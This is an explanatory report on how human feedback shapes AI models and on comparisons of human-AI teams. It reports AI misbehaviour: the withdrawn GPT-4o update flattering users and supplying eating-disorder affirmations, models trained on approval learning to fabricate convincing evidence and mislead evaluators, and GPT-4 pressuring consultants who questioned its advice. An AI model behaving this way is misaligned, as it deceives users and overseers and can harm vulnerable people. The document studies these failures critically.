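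Jia and colleagues tested the domain revisions on about 1,200 pairs of answers in Chinese. Agreement with human preferences rose from 80.9% to 82.3%, a difference of about 17 pairs, which could be chance. The automatic search had a larger effect on another benchmark, where the experts' original guideline scored 85.4% and the revised one 90.7%. But the search depended on the human labels to identify improvements.

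These experts revised the guideline before training began. People could also read some of the model's answers during training and revise the rubric when they saw a new fault. In Scale AI's medical runs, reading 20 answers at each of 19 checkpoints would have meant reading 380 answers out of about a million. A model can learn to game human approval too, but readers would probably have noticed that the answers had nearly tripled in length.

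## User ratings that trained a model to flatter

People can also reward the wrong thing when they judge answers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users. Part of the reward in its training came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Flattery is a form of sycophancy, which includes praising weak work and agreeing with mistaken beliefs. It is easy to confuse with following a client's taste. If the owner of the outdoor shop wants a casual product page, an agent should write one. But if she asks whether her own slogan is good, and the agent praises it only to please her, she may approve of the answer without benefiting from it.

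### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gives more detail.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the clicks, so how much the clicks contributed is unknown.

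Besides flattering people, the new model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

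Before OpenAI released the update, automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reaction and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

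The user trial was badly suited to catching this fault. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two replies, and how much people use the model. If training on clicks makes a model better at earning clicks, a trial that counts clicks will show an improvement. The experts instead judged whether the model followed OpenAI's written principles. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

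### How training amplifies a small preference

Suppose many users ask a model to assess slogans they have written. They rate the reply straight away, before any customer has seen the slogan, so the rating mostly reflects how the reply made them feel. If raters choose praise over equally well-written criticism 55% of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores praise higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. The ratings don't record that this difference comes from vanity, so the reward model treats praise as a sign of quality. A model fitted to thumbs-up clicks, which rate one reply at a time, can learn the same association.

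Training then exaggerates this lead, as it did with the formal and casual pages, but the result also depends on how often the model praised slogans before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of such training. If every flattering reply has the same lead g over every critical one, their formula reduces to

odds of flattery after training = odds before × exp(g / β)

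where β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a lead of 0.20 and β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that praised 30% of slogans before training would praise 76% afterwards, although raters had only a slight preference for praise.

The same training would raise flattery from 1% to only 7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little flattery to amplify when a model strongly favors one answer whatever the user believes. A model that has learned the capital of France will rarely name another city even before this training, but it could easily write either praise or criticism of a slogan.

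Combining several rewards can also abruptly change which response scores highest. Suppose the main reward scores honest criticism 0.3 higher than flattery, while the reward based on user clicks scores flattery 0.5 higher. A weighted average favours flattery once the click reward has more than 37.5% of the weight. OpenAI's accounts don't give the actual weights, but this is one way that changes that looked harmless individually could cause trouble together.

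Flattery is hardest to detect in advice, opinions and creative work. People can check a date against a calendar, and faulty code may fail a test. But when a model pleases a user by praising their slogan, the conversation looks the same whether or not the slogan deserved the praise.

### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 labelled the replies on 23 features, such as whether they were truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and the researchers used the labels to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage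 points.

The researchers also tested the preference model (a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it replies to 266 common misconceptions. It rated a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the model usually rated the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts. Optimising against the preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

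Agreement is often deserved, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the reply people chose agreed with the user more than the one they rejected, and how often it agreed less. The last column gives the difference for invalid claims about morals or relationships.

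| Dataset | Who judged | Chosen reply more agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable | Difference | Difference on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

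The preference for agreement was weak overall, and it was often strongest where the user was right. This counts against the explanation that people always reward flattery. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up. Perhaps people are less willing to reward criticism of themselves. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts and replies, and the researchers didn't train models on them.

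### Evaluators misled by persuasive answers

Ratings can also fail when people try to reward accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the results were correct, and paid them more for accurate judgements. The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

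| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: model of Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions: model of human judgements on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs: two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved of their answers more often. In the second condition, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model's wrong answers included more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

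The programming reward automatically imitated how people check code, so only the two question-answering conditions trained on human judgements. The models were also small by current standards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often, but this remedy requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for subjective tasks such as writing a slogan.

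### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The researchers' experiments used some replies siding with the writer from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was already giving such advice five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

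Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version of the study in *Science*, reporting three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as either justified (the flattering version) or unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward flattery.

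The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the critical version, which treated people's behaviour as morally unacceptable. Nobody outside the conversation judged who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The survey came straight after the chat, so it measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

### Better judges, later judgements and reasons

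OpenAI's expert testers came closest to noticing the problem before release, which is a good reason to give expert judgement more weight than clicks. But expertise alone may not be enough, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced readers and programmers. More time might also help, because the answer key for the reading questions came from people too, three to five per question, and they had no time limit.

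An outside judge has no personal reason to enjoy the flattery. In Sharma and colleagues' test, crowdworkers who didn't hold the misconception usually preferred the helpful correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. When the advice is about a quarrel, an outside judge could also consider the other person's side.

Delayed ratings could measure benefit more directly. The shop owner could rate the advice about her slogan a month later, once customers had seen it. OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it reported no results from doing so in its two accounts. Delay makes it harder to tell which reply helped, and a user may remain satisfied after a model has wrongly convinced her that she was right.

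Written reasons for a rating could show whether a thumbs-up meant "this is accurate" or "this is kind", much as a written correction is more informative than a low score. But users may not recognise flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

Replacing users with a model and a written rubric doesn't necessarily prevent flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 such qualities, and on matching rubrics that favoured the opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics for desirable qualities and 36.9%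 with their opposites. The effect was small, and the researchers had chosen qualities likely to produce it, but it grew throughout training.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement in the reward just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so their method suits factual mistakes better than questions of taste.

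### Testing for flattery before release

Developers can test for flattery even when they can't say which answer is right. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, and found that they were more positive about the same work when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. This suggests flattery, because the quality of a poem doesn't depend on who is asking. A similar test presents both sides of a moral conflict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases.

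Another common test challenges a correct answer and counts how often the model changes it. The same paper warns that this count depends on both how strongly the challenge affects the model and how confident the model already was. A model can therefore seem less sycophantic after training simply because it has become more confident.

After the failed update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to giving hands-on testing more weight and to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions before release.

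Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, with 3,298 messages designed to invite flattery. The best model agreed inappropriately in 0.18% of cases and the worst in 47.88%. On average, the models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. The users were synthetic and a language model graded the replies, so these rates don't show how often flattery occurs in ordinary use. However, the grader matched human judgements on about 92% of the examples the researchers checked.

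In its first account, OpenAI also promised more personalisation, which could make flattery worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a short profile of the user just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

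## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Training on users' ratings can make a model worse. A person can also make a single result worse by changing something the AI got right. Measuring this requires comparing how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together do the same task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

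In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. The person could overrule the AI, but the AI didn't revise its work in response. The results are therefore better evidence about people taking over or editing an AI's work than about agents revising their own work after comments.

### The effect size and the baselines

The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

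g = (average score together − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and g includes a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 15 points, a g of 0.64 means a gain of almost 10 points, and a g of −0.23 means a loss of about 3.5.

| Experiments | People and AI together compared with | g | 95% interval |
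|---|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI | Better of the two (people) | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | Better of the two (AI) | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | Better of the two | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | Better of the two | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

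The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks. These are its results for spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over people | Gain over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 points | −4 points |
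| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 points | 17 points |

On the hotel reviews, people scored 14 points higher with AI than without it, but they would have done better still by always accepting the AI's answers. A study that didn't also test the AI alone would have shown only the improvement.

The right way to test whether human input improves an AI system's work is to compare the person and AI together with the AI alone. Comparing them with whichever does better alone is a stricter test, because the combination could improve on a weak AI and still do worse than a skilled person alone.

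The stricter comparison also assumes that someone knows in advance whether the person or the AI is better, which may not be true of a new task. When the two are about equally good, using whichever happened to score higher in that experiment as the baseline makes the combination look slightly worse than it is.

### Relative skill

People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation compared with the AI alone.

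Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The hotel review results fit this explanation. If participants had followed the AI in a randomly chosen 78% of cases and their own judgement in the rest, they would have scored about 69% (0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55), which matches their actual score. They may have been unable to tell which of the AI's answers to reject on this task.

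Participants had room to do much better on the hotel reviews. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 12% of the reviews (0.27 × 0.45), so someone who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's would have scored 88%. For the birds, the same calculation gives 95%, and participants reached 90%. An average of two accuracies can't exceed the higher one, so participants must have been choosing well between their own answers and the AI's on the birds.

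Results varied widely around these averages. In the comparisons with the better of the person or the AI alone, only about 2% of the variation came from sampling error, and the features the researchers examined explained only part of the rest. Experiments where people outperformed the AI may also have differed in other ways from those where the AI outperformed people.

### When overruling the AI lowers the result

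Suppose an AI system is right with probability a. A reviewer spoils a share h of its correct outputs and fixes a share f of its wrong ones. The accuracy after review is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

Take 100 hotel reviews, of which the AI classifies 73 correctly. If the reviewer overturns 11 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, the final score is 73 − 11 + 7 = 69. This reviewer has some skill, because she overturned 26% of the wrong answers and only 15% of the correct ones. She lowered the score anyway, because there were far more correct answers to spoil. (The published figures don't give the actual number of overrides, and other combinations would also produce 69%.)

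Review raises accuracy only if f/h, the reviewer's chance of overturning a wrong answer divided by her chance of overturning a correct one, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy. When the AI is right half the time, she only has to be more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a correct one. At 73% accuracy, she has to be more than 2.7 times as likely, and at 90%, more than nine times. The same arithmetic explains why a client's correction needed to be 90% accurate when 90% of clients wanted the same tone. As AI systems improve, a reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from raising accuracy to lowering it.

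Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person can be worth including if she prevents rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. The reviewer above would be worth including if each error she fixed was more than about 1.6 times as harmful as each one she introduced.

A subjective task may have no correct output for a person to spoil. When the owner of the outdoor shop deletes a joke from the jacket page, she is the best judge of whether she likes the result, so in that respect she resembles the people who were better than the AI. She may be a worse judge of whether customers will buy the jacket. By analogy, her corrections should help more when they concern her own taste than sales, but the meta-analysis didn't test this.

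### Decision tasks and creation tasks

About 85% of the effects came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Only 34 of the 370 (9%) came from creation tasks, which had open-ended answers. Combinations showed performance losses on decision tasks and gains on creation tasks. The gain on creation tasks was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

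MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) says that human-AI partnerships "showed much promise in creative tasks". This is a generous reading of 34 effects with an interval from a small loss to a medium gain. Creation tasks also differ from subjective ones, since choosing the better of two slogans is subjective but counts as a decision, and writing an answer to a factual question counts as creation.

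Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide between people and AI than decision tasks are. A person might supply the idea for a picture or a document, and the AI might fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain over the better of people or AI working alone was 0.22, but this estimate was also too uncertain to rule out zero.

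The search for studies ended in June 2023, so the AI systems were old by current standards. Most were not generative, so few of them resemble an agent that writes a product page.

### The update for generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Their October 2026 results cover 1,955 effects from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Excluding outlying experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20, but it remained significant.

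There is much less evidence for the shortfall than for the gain, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The rest compared the combination only with people alone, so they can't show whether people helped the AI. The gain over people alone may also be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

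As in the earlier analysis, people gained more from AI when it was better than they were. They could still make the AI's results worse, as they did with the hotel reviews. The AI was much better than people on decision tasks, while the two were closer on creation tasks.

Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, including when measured relative to whichever did better alone. The researchers call these analyses exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

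AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers. The researchers made similar small checks themselves. They say larger independent audits are still needed, because different models can make the same mistakes.

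### Editing text written by AI

Revising scientific abstracts more closely resembles correcting an agent's draft. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that human revision did not improve the abstracts' final quality, although editors made an average of 300 changes per session.

AI-written abstracts scored higher than human-written ones on structure and on how clearly sentences showed who did what, but lower on overall coherence. These differences remained after editing. Editors mostly replaced or cut words and seldom reorganised the text. That may explain why coherence stayed low, since fixing it often means moving or rewriting whole sentences. Editing improved the weaker parts of an abstract more than the parts that were already good.

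People may also change too little. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that participants changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones. They also rated the AI-written abstracts more readable (73 against 68 on average). The paper attributes the lighter editing mainly to the text itself, not to people's beliefs about AI. Participants with doctorates were an exception and edited the AI-written abstracts more heavily. The number of changes doesn't show whether the extra editing helped, since an expert can make a sound sentence worse by rewriting it.

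### Arguing with a model

A reviewer can also notice a real fault and then dismiss it because the model's reply persuades her. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the model's replies when consultants questioned its advice.

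When consultants challenged its conclusion, GPT-4 first added statistics that supported it. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept the conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider range of arguments and appeals. The researchers conclude that when people try to check an answer, the model can respond by trying to persuade them. They recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a separate model criticise the answer.

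Walsh doesn't say how many consultants changed their minds or how many of their objections were valid. The study shows that the model pressured reviewers, but not how often this made the final recommendation worse. It also had no comparison group using a model that responded neutrally.

The education technology writer Stephen Downes doubts that the business case has a correct answer. He also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that a model asked to validate its answer will defend it, much as a person would.

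The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had the opposite fault and confirmed whatever users already believed. A reviewer can infer little about whether her objection is right from whether a model agrees with it or resists it.

### Trust and perceived accuracy

Giving feedback can also change how good people think a system is, even when its performance stays the same. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment in which 153 people saw a system that supposedly detected faces in photographs, but whose outputs the researchers had all prepared by hand. Everyone judged whether each output was right. One group also corrected the errors by drawing and deleting boxes, and believed the system was learning from these corrections.

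Across three rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%, but every participant saw 18 errors in 90 images. Participants who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, stayed the same or fell. The researchers suggest that correcting an error makes it easier to remember.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three further experiments, all with accuracy fixed at 80%. The new results only partly support the abstract's claim that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy on the objective task, whether or not the system improved, but had no such effect when the feedback was subjective.

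The first experiment used the face detector again, with 107 people. Trust did not differ significantly between those who drew boxes and those who only marked outputs as right or wrong. The difference in perceived accuracy was borderline, and the researchers reported it as not significant. The only significant difference was that people who drew boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse. The detector's accuracy never changed in this experiment, so the claim about improvement comes from the 2020 study. The experiment also reused data from 2020 for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent replication.

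The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a program that classified passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each classification. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the classification and rated the words, and some also chose their own five words. The researchers found no significant differences in trust or perceived accuracy between these groups.

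This is weak evidence that subjectivity protects trust. The classifications had correct answers, and only the choice of words was partly a matter of opinion. The word lists also explained the program's decisions in a way that boxes around faces did not. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity directly.

The experiments give clearer evidence that people misjudge changes in an AI's accuracy. Participants thought the face detector had become less accurate over the three rounds and the text classifier more accurate, although both stayed at 80%. They thought the text classifier had improved whether or not they gave feedback, so an owner who feels that an agent has learned from her comments could be making the same mistake. She could check by comparing early and late drafts on similar requests without knowing which came first.
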